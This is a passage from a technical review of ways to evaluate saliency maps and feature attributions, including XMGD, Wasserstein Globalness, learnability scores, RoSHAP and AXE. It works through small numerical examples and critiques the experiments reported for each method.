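W₂² = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁^½ S₂ S₁^½)^½)

Here m is the centre of a blob, S is the covariance matrix that describes its width and tilt, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two round blobs with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula reduces to |m₁ − m₂|² + 2(s₁ − s₂)². If their centres are 0.3 apart and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

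A mixture has several blobs, so the computer also has to find the cheapest way to match them:

MW(P, Q) = the smallest possible sum of γᵢⱼ × W₂²(blob i of P, blob j of Q)

The weight moved from blob i to blob j is γᵢⱼ. Matching a few blobs is much easier than rearranging the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 map. One comparison, including the fitting, took about a minute.

The blobs make XMGD less sensitive to stray bright pixels, but rescaling the maps discards information that may matter. For the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3, A = (2, 1, 0) is correct, while C = (5, 4, 3) credits x3, which the model ignores. Rescaling turns both into (1, 0.5, 0), so if these were pixels in an image, XMGD would treat the two maps as identical.

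Squaring the distances also favors maps that highlight a pixel between the correct ones over maps that highlight only one of them. Suppose a network relies equally on the first and last of the four pixels, so the correct map is (½, 0, 0, ½). P gets one of them right, and Q highlights a pixel that the network does not use. Correcting P means moving half the material three pixels, for a weighted squared distance of ½ × 9 = 4.5. Correcting Q means moving half of it one pixel and half two pixels, for ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, so the worse map scores better. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 1.5 for both. Bylinskii and colleagues found a similar tendency in the ordinary version on photographs where people had looked at several places.

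### The deepfake experiments

Rhodes and colleagues tested XMGD on detectors of deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or swapped faces. They used 1,000 real videos and 5,000 fakes made by five generators. They applied four explanation methods to seven detectors, producing nearly a million saliency maps. They then compared XMGD with KL divergence and SSIM in three ways.

The first test was how much the distances varied. With the maps averaged over the detectors, XMGD separated the four methods more clearly than the other two measures did. This is useful if the differences mean something, but variation alone is weak evidence for a measure, since random numbers would also vary.

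They then compared XMGD with three scores that do require running the detectors.

| Method | Increase in accuracy, unhighlighted pixels removed (higher is better) | Drop in accuracy, unhighlighted pixels removed (lower is better) | Drop in accuracy, highlighted pixels removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | −0.082 | 1.064 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.561 | 0.289 | 0.201 |
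| Guided Backpropagation | 0.518 | 0.229 | −0.120 |
| Plain gradients | 0.358 | 0.344 | −0.070 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method on all three scores, and XMGD also set it apart from the others. Rhodes and colleagues regard this as critical evidence that XMGD can capture insights about the model without running it. But XMGD showed only that the maps from Integrated Gradients were different. The distances would have been the same if those maps had been the worst on all three scores, so the detectors had to be run to find out that they were the best.

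The third test was whether XMGD gives similar results for similar models. The XMGD distances between the four methods' maps were calculated for each pairing of a detector and a generator. These distances should correlate more strongly between pairings that share a detector or a generator than between pairings that share neither.

| Cases compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same generator, different detector | 0.813 |
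| Same detector, different generator | 0.810 |
| Both different | 0.742 |

The order is as Rhodes and colleagues expected, but four methods form only six pairs, so each correlation is calculated from six different distances. With so few numbers, a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. They say that this result needs more exploration.

The experiments also leave out the most informative competitor, the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the pixels, so they cannot show whether fitting mixtures improves on it. The claimed robustness to stray pixels is a reasonable inference from how XMGD works, but the experiments did not measure it.

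### Why a distance cannot show which map is right

The distance between the maps P and Q for the same prediction is 1 regardless of which pixel the network relied on, so it can't show whether either map is right. P is right if the network relied on the first pixel, Q is right if it relied on the second, and both are wrong if it relied on the fourth.

A distance between two saliency maps depends only on the maps, not on the model behind them, so these comparisons avoid the problems caused by altering inputs or retraining. For the same reason, no such distance, however refined, can measure faithfulness, which is a relation between an explanation and a model.

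The map closest to all the others may not be the most accurate, because many methods share a design and their mistakes may not be independent. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, and LIME and SHAP both fit a linear surrogate, so a shared fault could easily look like a consensus. In the steering experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed, three methods agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects on the language model.

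To judge which map is better, researchers need a reference map that they have reason to believe is correct.

### Images made to have a known explanation

Researchers can get a reference by making the images themselves. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and trained networks to tell the classes apart. The pixels of the blocks served as the correct explanation. They scored 16 explanation methods and four baselines that do not use the network by the Wasserstein distance from each map to these pixels.

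No method was best in every test. A simple edge filter beat nearly all of the explanation methods when the blocks could appear anywhere, at any of four rotations, on a smoothly varying background. The filter does not use the network, but its maps were close to the reference because the blocks have sharp edges.

This weakness depends on the images. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, found that edge filters matched or beat their new method, PatternLocal, in the same setting. But the filters failed in their examples of brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. A benchmark with sharp shapes on a plain background may therefore be a poor guide to how methods perform on medical images.

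In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) gave different parts of the image different degrees of importance. In one of their tasks, a network had to compute a weighted sum of the circles, squares and crosses in a picture, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. They argue that a network that predicts this sum well must have learned the weights, so each shape's weight is its correct attribution. To check this, they compared these reference attributions with maps from LIME and found small Wasserstein distances, between 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check is somewhat circular, because the reference is meant to test methods like LIME. But the pictures contained at most six shapes, so LIME could use every combination of them instead of a random sample.

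*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), by the same three researchers, used this approach to compare 13 explanation methods on three datasets. The table shows some results for the first dataset, which has a striped background.

| Method | Wasserstein distance (rank) | Overlap (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 (1) | 0.060 (7) |
| LRP | 0.053 (2) | 0.099 (1) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 (3) | 0.077 (3) |
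| Grad-CAM | 0.225 (6) | 0.084 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 (9) | 0.027 (13) |

Even with an agreed reference, changing the distance measure moved Guided Backpropagation from first place to seventh. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute such differences to faint noise, which measures of overlap penalise more heavily.

Guided Backpropagation ranked first by Wasserstein distance on all three datasets, tying with LRP on one. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network. Because its maps tend to trace edges and the reference consists of clearly outlined shapes, the method may have done well for the same reason as the edge filter in XAI-TRIS. The comparison had no edge filter as a control, so it cannot rule this out.

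### What the model used and what the data contain

A synthetic reference comes from the rule that generated the data, but a network may have learned a different rule. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network might use only some of the pixels in a block. Suppose the block covers the first two of four pixels, so the reference is (½, ½, 0, 0), but the network uses only the first. The faithful map is P = (1, 0, 0, 0), which is at distance ½ from the reference, while a map that wrongly splits the attribution equally between the two pixels is at distance zero. Clark and colleagues therefore also report the share of the attribution that falls inside the block, which is 100% for both maps.

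Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, try to ensure that the network follows the intended rule. They drew filled and empty shapes over busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same range of backgrounds for every class, so the background could not help to identify the shape. Their networks were right about 99% of the time, which they take as evidence that the networks relied on the shapes. This is convincing evidence that the networks did not use the scenery to identify the shapes, but it does not show which parts of a shape mattered. For example, a network may need to look at the background inside an empty circle to tell that the circle is not filled.

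They then used the reference to evaluate the metrics. The average drop in confidence when only the highlighted regions remain had the lowest correlation with closeness to the reference. Rhodes and colleagues used this metric as one of their three scores to check XMGD.

The conflict is sharper when a network uses a feature that carries no information about the answer by itself. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two measurements, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. A model can recover the signal exactly by calculating x1 − x2. Because x2 alone reveals nothing about the signal, they count any importance assigned to it as a false positive, and they designed PatternLocal to remove it. That suits a doctor looking for signs of disease, but not an auditor checking which inputs the model uses, because changing x2 alone changes the model's output.

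Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore take the reference from the model. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Software can draw the same bird without its wings, which leaves no hole to fill. The importance of a part is the change in the output when it is missing:

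gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This reference reflects what the network does, even if the network learned the wrong rule. Like the single-patch test of Hesse and colleagues, it can miss evidence that the network can use from either of two places. Calculating the reference requires altering the input and running the model, so the comparison is no longer model-independent.

### What the distances are good for

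A distance between two saliency maps is enough to tell whether an explanation has changed, because the earlier map serves as the reference. The weight-randomisation test works this way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new kind of transformer and reports the correlation between its maps before and after. The test needs the model to produce the maps, but not to compare them.

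The choice of distance can affect the result of this test. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM favors noisy methods, but the Wasserstein distance would have the opposite bias. The maps (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½) have no bright pixel in common, but turning one into the other only requires moving each half of the material by one pixel. Under the Wasserstein distance, two maps of fine noise spread over a large photograph would therefore count as nearly identical, and the method that produced them would fail the test.

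Distances between saliency maps can also show how stable a model's explanations are. *Explain To Me* (2023) measures how much the saliency maps of synthetic-face detectors vary between independent training runs, and how closely they follow geometric changes to the image. A distance between the old and new maps might show that a retrained detector makes the same predictions from different parts of the face, which its accuracy would not show.

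An auditor with thousands of predictions could use the distance between two methods' saliency maps to decide which predictions to examine. If the maps are far apart, the auditor has a reason to test the model itself. The choice of method matters little when the maps are nearly the same, although both may be wrong.

XMGD can compare two sets of maps by averaging the maps in each set first, but this hides how much the maps vary. A method that highlights the left eye in half the photographs and the right eye in the other half has the same average map as one that always highlights both. Hill and colleagues avoid this by keeping the explanations separate and measuring how they are distributed over the dataset.

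## Comparing all the explanations a method gives

Running an explanation method on every input in a dataset produces a cloud of explanations, one point per input. For the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3, plain gradients give (2, 1, 0) for every patient, so the cloud is a single point. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives (2·x1, x2, 0), so its cloud spreads out as the inputs vary between patients. Hill and colleagues call a method fully global if it gives every input the same explanation, and say its globalness falls as its explanations spread more evenly.

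They compare choosing a method to choosing between two models with similar accuracy, where the usual advice is to take the simpler one. A method whose explanations vary less is simpler in this sense, because each explanation covers more of the data. They propose using globalness to choose between methods that are about equally faithful, not to replace faithfulness scores. It could not replace them, because a method that gave every patient the attribution B = (0, 1, 2) would be exactly as global as plain gradients, even though B is wrong.

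### Six requirements for a measure

Hill and colleagues begin with six properties that any measure of globalness should have:

1. It is never negative.
2. A slight change in the cloud changes the score only slightly.
3. A mixture of two clouds never scores above the weighted average of their separate scores, because mixing adds variety.
4. The score is zero for a perfectly even spread of explanations, and only for that.
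5. No cloud scores higher than a single explanation repeated for every input.
6. The score stays the same if the cloud changes in a way that preserves all the distances between explanations, such as a shift or a mirror image. It must be able to change when those distances change.

The sixth property rules out entropy, which depends only on how often each explanation occurs, not on how different the explanations are. In one example, the explanations are single numbers that form two clumps, around −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moves the first clump to around 12, which shrinks the gap from 15 to 9. The explanations are now more alike, but the entropy stays at 2.09, while the measure that Hill and colleagues propose rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

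KL divergence fails for the same reason. The divergence of a distribution of explanations from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy of the explanations, so a change that doesn't affect the entropy doesn't affect the divergence either.

### The distance from an even spread

The paper proposes Wasserstein Globalness, which is the Wasserstein distance between the explanations a method gives and an even spread over the possible explanations. It measures how far whole explanations would have to move through the space of possible explanations to become evenly spread, rather than how far material would have to move between pixels.

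For attributions, the even spread fills a ball around zero whose radius is the length of the longest explanation from any of the compared methods. Hill and colleagues shift each cloud so that its average is zero before measuring. They use the order-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance travelled. They then divide it by the distance for a method that always gives the same explanation, which puts the score between 0 and 1.

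The calculation is easy when each explanation is one number between −1 and 1. If a method always gives 0, every value in the even spread has to move to 0. The average squared distance is 1/3, and its square root is 0.577. If a method gives −0.5 and +0.5 equally often, the lower half of the spread moves to −0.5 and the upper half to +0.5. The average squared distance is then 1/12, and its square root is 0.289.

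| The method's answers | Distance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.577 | 1 |
| −0.5 and +0.5, equally often | 0.289 | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and +1, equally often | 0.577 | 1 |

The last row is a problem because a method that gives half the inputs one extreme answer and half the opposite one gets the same score as a method that never changes its answer. The fifth property allows this tie for first place. But the score should fall as explanations become more diverse, and it instead doubles from the second row to the last, where the two answers are further apart.

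The choice of radius can also reverse a ranking. Suppose we add a third method whose attributions reach 2, so the even spread now runs from −2 to 2. The score of the method that gives −0.5 and +0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.66, while the score of the method that gives −1 and +1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Hill and colleagues tested larger radii on a single clump of artificial explanations and on SmoothGrad explanations of a survey about divorce. The scores rose but the order stayed the same, so the reversal may happen only when the explanations form separate clumps, as they do in this example.

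The score also depends on the scale of the attributions. If the method that gives −0.5 and +0.5 divided all its attributions by ten, its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.93, although its explanations would contain the same information. Explanation methods often use different scales, so a tester should rescale their outputs before comparing them, or compare only rankings. Hill and colleagues describe a version of the score for rankings, which counts the pairs of features that two explanations put in opposite orders and uses a uniform distribution over all possible orders.

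The paper also presents a proof that its measure has all six properties, but the proof of the third is valid only for the order-1 distance. For methods that select features instead of scoring them, the even spread covers every possible selection. For example, with a single feature and the order-2 distance before normalising, a method that always selects the feature scores 0.71, and one that selects it half the time scores 0. An equal mixture of the two selects it 75% of the time and scores 0.5, which is above the average of the first two scores, 0.35. The squared distance avoids this problem and ranks methods in the same order, so the error matters little in practice.

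### How many explanations it takes

Nobody has the full distribution of explanations, so a tester has to estimate the distance from a sample. Hill and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error. For N explanations with d features, its slowest-shrinking part can fall only as fast as

N^(−1/d)

Halving this quantity takes 2^d times as many explanations, where d is the number of features. With 10 features that is 1,024 times as many, and with the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit it is impossible. The actual error may be far below the limit, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

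The main approximation they use in practice, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto many random lines. The most efficient way to move the material along a line is to match the points in order, so the distance on each line is quick to compute. The method then averages these distances. The scores are repeatable. When Hill and colleagues resampled the explanations, the standard errors were at most 0.014 in all but one case, though this does not show how close the scores are to the exact distance.

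### A tie on digits and a jagged boundary

In the main experiment, Hill and colleagues plotted globalness against three faithfulness scores. One was inclusion AUC, which resembles insertion but starts with every feature masked and measures how often the model's prediction matches its original one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2, with standard errors between 0.18 and 0.50: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and SmoothGrad with a moderate amount of noise. Hill and colleagues recommend breaking such ties by choosing the most global method, which here was SmoothGrad.

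The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods tied on only one of many conflicting faithfulness scores. The four methods even included Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight-randomisation test.

SmoothGrad's advantage may have a cause unrelated to simplicity. The experiment rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, and this version of SmoothGrad added noise that was equally large. Another version used noise ten times larger and was almost fully global. Noise that large hides the digit, so the map describes how the network responds to noise, and that response is much the same for every image.

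More global methods did not always score better on faithfulness. SAGE, which gives one explanation for a whole dataset, did well on the divorce survey, where 170 people answered 54 questions. On photographs, moderately smoothed gradients did better than plain gradients, which were the least global.

The other important experiment used artificial data called Jagged Boundary, where the correct explanation is known. The points form two equal clusters on a plane. The first feature separates the two classes in one cluster, and the second feature separates them in the other. Hill and colleagues made the boundary between the classes increasingly jagged, retrained the network each time, and checked how often each method gave the largest attribution to the correct feature.

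Integrated Gradients was the most accurate method, and its globalness was low, like that of the correct explanations. SAGE did badly because its single explanation can be right for only one of the two clusters. Hill and colleagues conclude that a method does better when its globalness matches that of the data. Here, this conflicts with the tie-breaking rule of preferring the more global method. If a faithfulness score had failed to separate SAGE from Integrated Gradients, following the tie-breaking rule would have meant choosing SAGE. Matching globalness to the data would have led to the correct choice, but with real data nobody knows the right amount of globalness in advance.

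### Explanations that a network can learn to predict

*The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) measures regularity differently, by training a second network to predict a method's explanations from the images. Tan argues that a well-trained classifier should follow some consistent rule, such as recognising horses by their legs, and that the second network should be able to learn the explanations if they reveal that rule. The scoring doesn't alter any images, so it causes no distribution shift.

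The second network is an autoencoder, a type of network that squeezes its input into a short code and builds an output from the code. Tan chose a design that could reproduce MNIST digits almost perfectly, to make sure it was powerful enough. For each explanation method, a fresh copy learned to turn each digit into its saliency map. Tan then compared the predicted maps with the real ones on new digits:

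Score = learnability × class separation

Learnability is the average of three numbers: the correlation between the predicted and real attributions, the correlation between their ranks, and the overlap between their top 25% of pixels. Class separation measures how much more alike the predicted attributions are for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

LIME is a convenient test case because its explanations are known to be noisy when it runs the model only a few times. Tan divided each image into 50 regions and varied how many altered images LIME could use.

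| Altered images per explanation | Learnability | Class separation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.316 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.341 | 0.877 | 0.296 |
| 50 | 0.425 | 1.017 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 500 | 0.553 | 0.973 | 0.536 |

Ten altered images are far too few for LIME to estimate the effects of 50 regions, and the resulting maps had a learnability of 0.103, barely above the 0.083 for random maps. The score therefore detects noise well. But LIME's errors in this experiment were random, and the score would miss consistent errors, because a method that was wrong in the same way every time would be easy to learn.

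Tan recognises part of this problem and calls it the trap of the "simple rule". A method that highlighted the same pixel in every image would be perfectly learnable but useless. The class separation term is meant to detect such methods. Plain gradients had the highest learnability of the eight standard methods (0.622) but the lowest class separation (0.389), and Tan suspects that they are an example of the trap.

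But sometimes the same explanation for every input is correct. The small model has the same gradient for every patient, so correct maps of its gradients would have no class separation and would score about zero, the worst result on that measure. Wasserstein Globalness also gives higher scores to more regular explanations, but it would give these its highest score.

Class separation also doesn't measure whether an explanation depends on the model. A method that ignored the model and returned the image itself as the explanation would probably get an excellent score, because the autoencoder can reproduce digits almost perfectly and two images of a 7 usually look more alike than a 7 and a 3. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps tend to trace edges, may have benefited in a similar way. It scored 0.330, the highest of the six gradient-based methods, compared with 0.241 for plain gradients and 0.200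 for Integrated Gradients.

LIME and Kernel SHAP did best, at 0.479 each. LIME with 100 altered images had scored 0.498 in the earlier test, so a difference of 0.02 probably means little. SmoothGrad raised the score of plain gradients from 0.241 to 0.514 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.200 to 0.426. Tan takes this as a sign that smoothing improves explanations. But smoothing removes speckle that a network cannot predict, so it would probably have raised the scores even if the smoothed maps were no closer to what the classifier used.

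Tan tested the score only on MNIST, where every digit is centred and about the same size. Explanations of photographs are harder to compare. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that two maps can highlight the same pixels when the network is responding to different features. Two maps can also differ greatly because the same feature, such as the dark fur around a panda's eyes, appears in different places. Wasserstein Globalness also has this weakness when it compares saliency maps pixel by pixel.

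### Explanations from retrained models

Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only explanations of the same image. They train several networks on different parts of a dataset, so that for any image some networks have trained on it and others have not. Their first score, MeGe, is high when two networks that both classify the image correctly have similar explanations:

MeGe = 1 ÷ (1 + average distance between the explanations)

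A network that ignored the images could give identical explanations every time, so a second score, ReCo, measures whether explanations differ when one network is right and the other is wrong. Both scores depend on the networks as well as the explanation method. Networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs scored higher than ordinary networks with similar accuracy.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use retraining to get a whole distribution for each feature's attribution. They draw a random sample of the training data with replacement, train a model on it, and compute SHAP values for the examples left out of the sample. For each feature they add up the sizes of these values, and then repeat the process many times. The result ranks features, whereas the scores from Hill, Tan and Fel compare methods or models:

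RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² ÷ s

P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is their standard deviation. Suppose two features' totals are never zero and both have a median of 10. If the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 5, their scores are 50 and 20, so the steadier feature ranks higher.

To test the method, they generated 600 examples with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the answer.

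| Ranking | Real features in the top 12 |
|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 |
| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 |
| LIME | 6 |
| SHAP, one run | 5 |

The single SHAP run placed the strongest of the ten features 669th. RoSHAP did as well by this count with ten runs as with 1,000, although its lowest-ranked real feature came 317th instead of 85th. This is good evidence that one run is a poor way to find out which features matter in the data, but not that SHAP was wrong about the model from that run, which may not have used the strongest feature.

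The same ambiguity appears in a photograph of a ship. Xiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of a vision transformer, most of which classified the ship correctly. The largest SHAP value fell on the water in one version and on the ship in another. The combined map highlights the ship. If the SHAP values are right, the first version recognised this ship by the water, and the combined map would mislead someone auditing that version.

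### Whether regular explanations are better ones

The best argument for regularity concerns a single model. Suppose two photographs differ imperceptibly, and the network responds the same way to any change in either of them. If a method gives them very different maps, at least one map must be wrong. Yeh and colleagues proved a version of this. If an explanation is much more sensitive to changes in the input than the model is, its worst infidelity in a small neighbourhood of that input must be large.

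More stable explanations can therefore be more faithful, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust explanations should help researchers uncover faithful ones, though it accepts that stability varies with the measure of faithfulness.

The argument applies only where the model is steady. Halfway between the two clusters of Jagged Boundary, the correct explanation switches from one feature to the other, and a method that changed smoothly there would be wrong on both sides. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) treat faithfulness as closeness to the gradient and robustness as similarity between the explanations of similar inputs. They argue that these properties, together with smoothness and low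 complexity, cannot all be at their best unless the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. For any other model, making explanations more regular beyond some point makes them less faithful.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) measured how faithfulness scores change with MeTFA, a technique that steadies explanations by running a method repeatedly and applying a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the standard faithfulness scores of some methods. It clearly raised "robust" versions of those scores, but the same paper introduced these versions, and they increase with the kind of stability that MeTFA adds.

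Regularity across retrained models is a much weaker sign of quality. Suppose again that clinic 1 treats exactly the patients with high blood glucose, so that x1 and x3 are always equal. Then these two models make the same prediction for every patient, and training could produce either:

f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3

g = 0·x1 + x2 + 2·x3

At the input (1, 1, 1), A = (2, 1, 0) is the correct explanation of f, and B = (0, 1, 2) is the correct explanation of g. A faithful method therefore has to rank the features in opposite orders for f and g, even though nobody could tell the two models apart by their predictions. Averaging the two explanations gives (1, 1, 1), which is stable but describes neither model.

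Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that this conflict is unavoidable when features are closely correlated and retraining can produce models that rely on different ones. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (without ties). In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models reduced reversals to less than 1%, but left interchangeable features tied. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and also found that some features' ranks differed greatly between models.

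Whether to average explanations depends on what someone wants to know. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness matters most to people who want to learn about the world. If several partly independent methods reach the same result, that result is wrong only if all of them have failed. Hancox-Li's example is a set of similarly accurate models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In models that gave less importance to race, criminal history mattered more, so an explanation of one model would be a poor guide to the patterns in the data. But a defendant is assessed by one particular model, and if that model relies on race, an average over the others could hide this.

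User studies show similar differences. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people audited models better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, but answered what-if questions better with robust ones. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) suggests identifying the properties a task requires and testing for them by computer before paying for user studies. Under that approach, regularity would be an advantage for some tasks and irrelevant or harmful for others.

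## Scoring explanations from the model's recorded predictions

One way to score an explanation is to run the model once on real data, record its predictions, and test whether the explanation helps to recover them. This takes the model into account, which distances between saliency maps do not. It also avoids running the model on altered inputs unlike its training data, which removal scores require. An auditor needs only the data records, the predictions and the explanations, which a company might share more readily than the model itself.

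This is an automated version of a simulatability study, with a simple predictor in place of the person.

### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE (short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation") on the principle that the features an explanation calls important should predict the model's output better than the rest. It relies on nearest neighbours, meaning the records most similar to a given one. The calculation has five steps:

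1. Take one record and its explanation, and pick the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Set aside every other column of the dataset.
3. Find the k records closest to this one on the remaining columns, and take the most common of the model's recorded outputs for them.
4. Check whether this matches the model's recorded output for the original record.
5. Repeat for every record. The score is the share of matches.

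The search for a record's nearest neighbours has to exclude that record, although the published algorithm omits this condition. Otherwise, with k = 1, almost every record would be its own nearest neighbour and almost any explanation would score 100%. A tester can avoid choosing n by repeating the calculation for every n and taking the area under the resulting curve.

AXE needs a yes-or-no output, so suppose the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3 classifies a patient as high-risk when f is at least 2. Each feature is 0 or 1, equally often and independently of the others, so a patient is high-risk exactly when x1 = 1. If every patient gets attribution A = (2, 1, 0) and n is 1, the neighbours share the patient's value of x1. They therefore all have the patient's output, and the score is 100%. If every patient gets B = (0, 1, 2), the neighbours share the patient's value of x3 instead. Half of them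 are high-risk whatever the patient's output, so the score is about 50%. C = (5, 4, 3) ranks the features in the same order as A, so it also scores 100%.

Rawal and colleagues give a similar example with 20,000 artificial records and a model that uses only the first of two features. For a typical record, the right explanation scored about 1 and the wrong one about 0.5, with any number of neighbours from 1 to 10,000.

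Rawal and colleagues also scored the four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. They conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behaviour. But each score appears to be the share of the five neighbours who received the same prediction, in which case SHAP's lead over LIME is two patients. AXE also ignores signs, so it cannot show whether the patient's weight counted for or against diabetes.

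### Three principles for a score

Rawal and colleagues argue that a good score should follow three principles. One is local contextualisation, which means that the score should not favour the same explanation for every input. The OpenXAI benchmark breaks this principle when it compares every explanation of a linear model with the model's coefficients, which are the same for every input.

Under model relativism, a score should not favour the same explanation for every model. This rules out any measure of faithfulness that ignores the model, including the pointing game and the distance to a fixed reference map. Such scores can still measure plausibility, or how well an explanation matches the rule that generated the data.

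Real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. On-manifold evaluation requires that the score for an explanation of a real input stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only outside the manifold. The prediction-gap scores PGI and PGU do not meet this requirement because they depend on the model's outputs for noisy copies of the data, which can fall outside the manifold.

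Model relativism and on-manifold evaluation can conflict. If x1 and x3 are always equal, f and the model g = 0·x1 + x2 + 2·x3 differ only on records that never occur, so on-manifold evaluation requires A to get the same score for both models. But Rawal and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that if two models make similar predictions through different mechanisms, a score should favour correspondingly different explanations, which here would be A for f and B for g. No score can meet both requirements in this case. AXE meets the on-manifold requirement because it depends only on predictions for real records, so it gives any explanation the same score for f and g.

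### Catching a disguised model

Fairwashing means using explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues tested PGI and PGU on ten disguised models that decide by race or sex when they receive a real person's record. The models behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP give them, so LIME or SHAP names a decoy feature instead of race or sex.

Rawal and colleagues ran the same test on AXE, using handwritten explanations that each ranked a single feature first. The table gives AXE's average scores for three of the models, all designed to fool LIME.

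| Dataset | Protected feature | Decoy | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |
| Communities and Crime | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 |

AXE correctly scored the protected feature highest for all ten models. PGI was right on seven and PGU on three.

AXE has a clear advantage over the prediction gap here because it never uses the artificial inputs on which the disguise depends. But the test was also easy because, on real people, each disguised model used only the protected feature, so one column almost determined the output. An auditor could have found this without any explanations by tabulating the recorded predictions by race or sex. The experiment did not include a model that combines a protected feature with many others, which a lender would be more likely to use.

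The scores in the last column are also a reason not to read AXE as a percentage of correctness. Features that the models ignored scored as high as 0.793, probably because one output was more common than the other, so neighbours tended to share it whichever features were used to find them.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

AXE uses an explanation's numbers only to choose features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, which Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer published in September 2026, uses the numbers themselves. It converts each explanation into a predictor that adds up one curve per feature:

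g(x) = level + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Each curve gives a feature's effect at every value it might take. Selbæk and Hammer fit only the level, which makes the average prediction match the model's average output. They then compare g with the model on records that played no part in making the explanation:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of g) ÷ (variance of the model's output)

A perfect copy of the model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Worse predictors have negative scores.

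Two of the four tested methods already produce curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average output if every record had a given value of one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes within narrow ranges, which keeps the altered records closer to real ones. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers, called attributions, for each record, so Selbæk and Hammer plot a feature's attributions against its values, sort the records into 20 bins, average the attributions in each bin and join the averages with straight lines. All four methods run the model on altered inputs to produce their explanations, but the scoring does not.

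Suppose the small model's features are independent and have equal variance, and each attribution gives the slopes of the three curves. A's slopes reproduce the model exactly, so its R² is 1. B's R² is −0.6. C's slopes are all too steep, so its R² is −4.4, although AXE could not distinguish C from A.

### What happens when features are independent

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves approximates the model with the lowest average squared error of any sum of one-feature curves. A PDP averages the model's predictions after pairing each value of a feature with every combination of the other features in the data. With independent features, this gives the same average as using only the records that have that value. The remaining error comes entirely from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

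Multiplying each curve by a fitted weight therefore cannot help when the features are independent, so an improvement suggests that the features are dependent. On artificial data with independent features, fitting weights changed R² by no more than 0.4% for three of the four model families, and slightly lowered it for random forests. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, fitting weights raised R² by 3.9% for random forests and 59% for neural networks.

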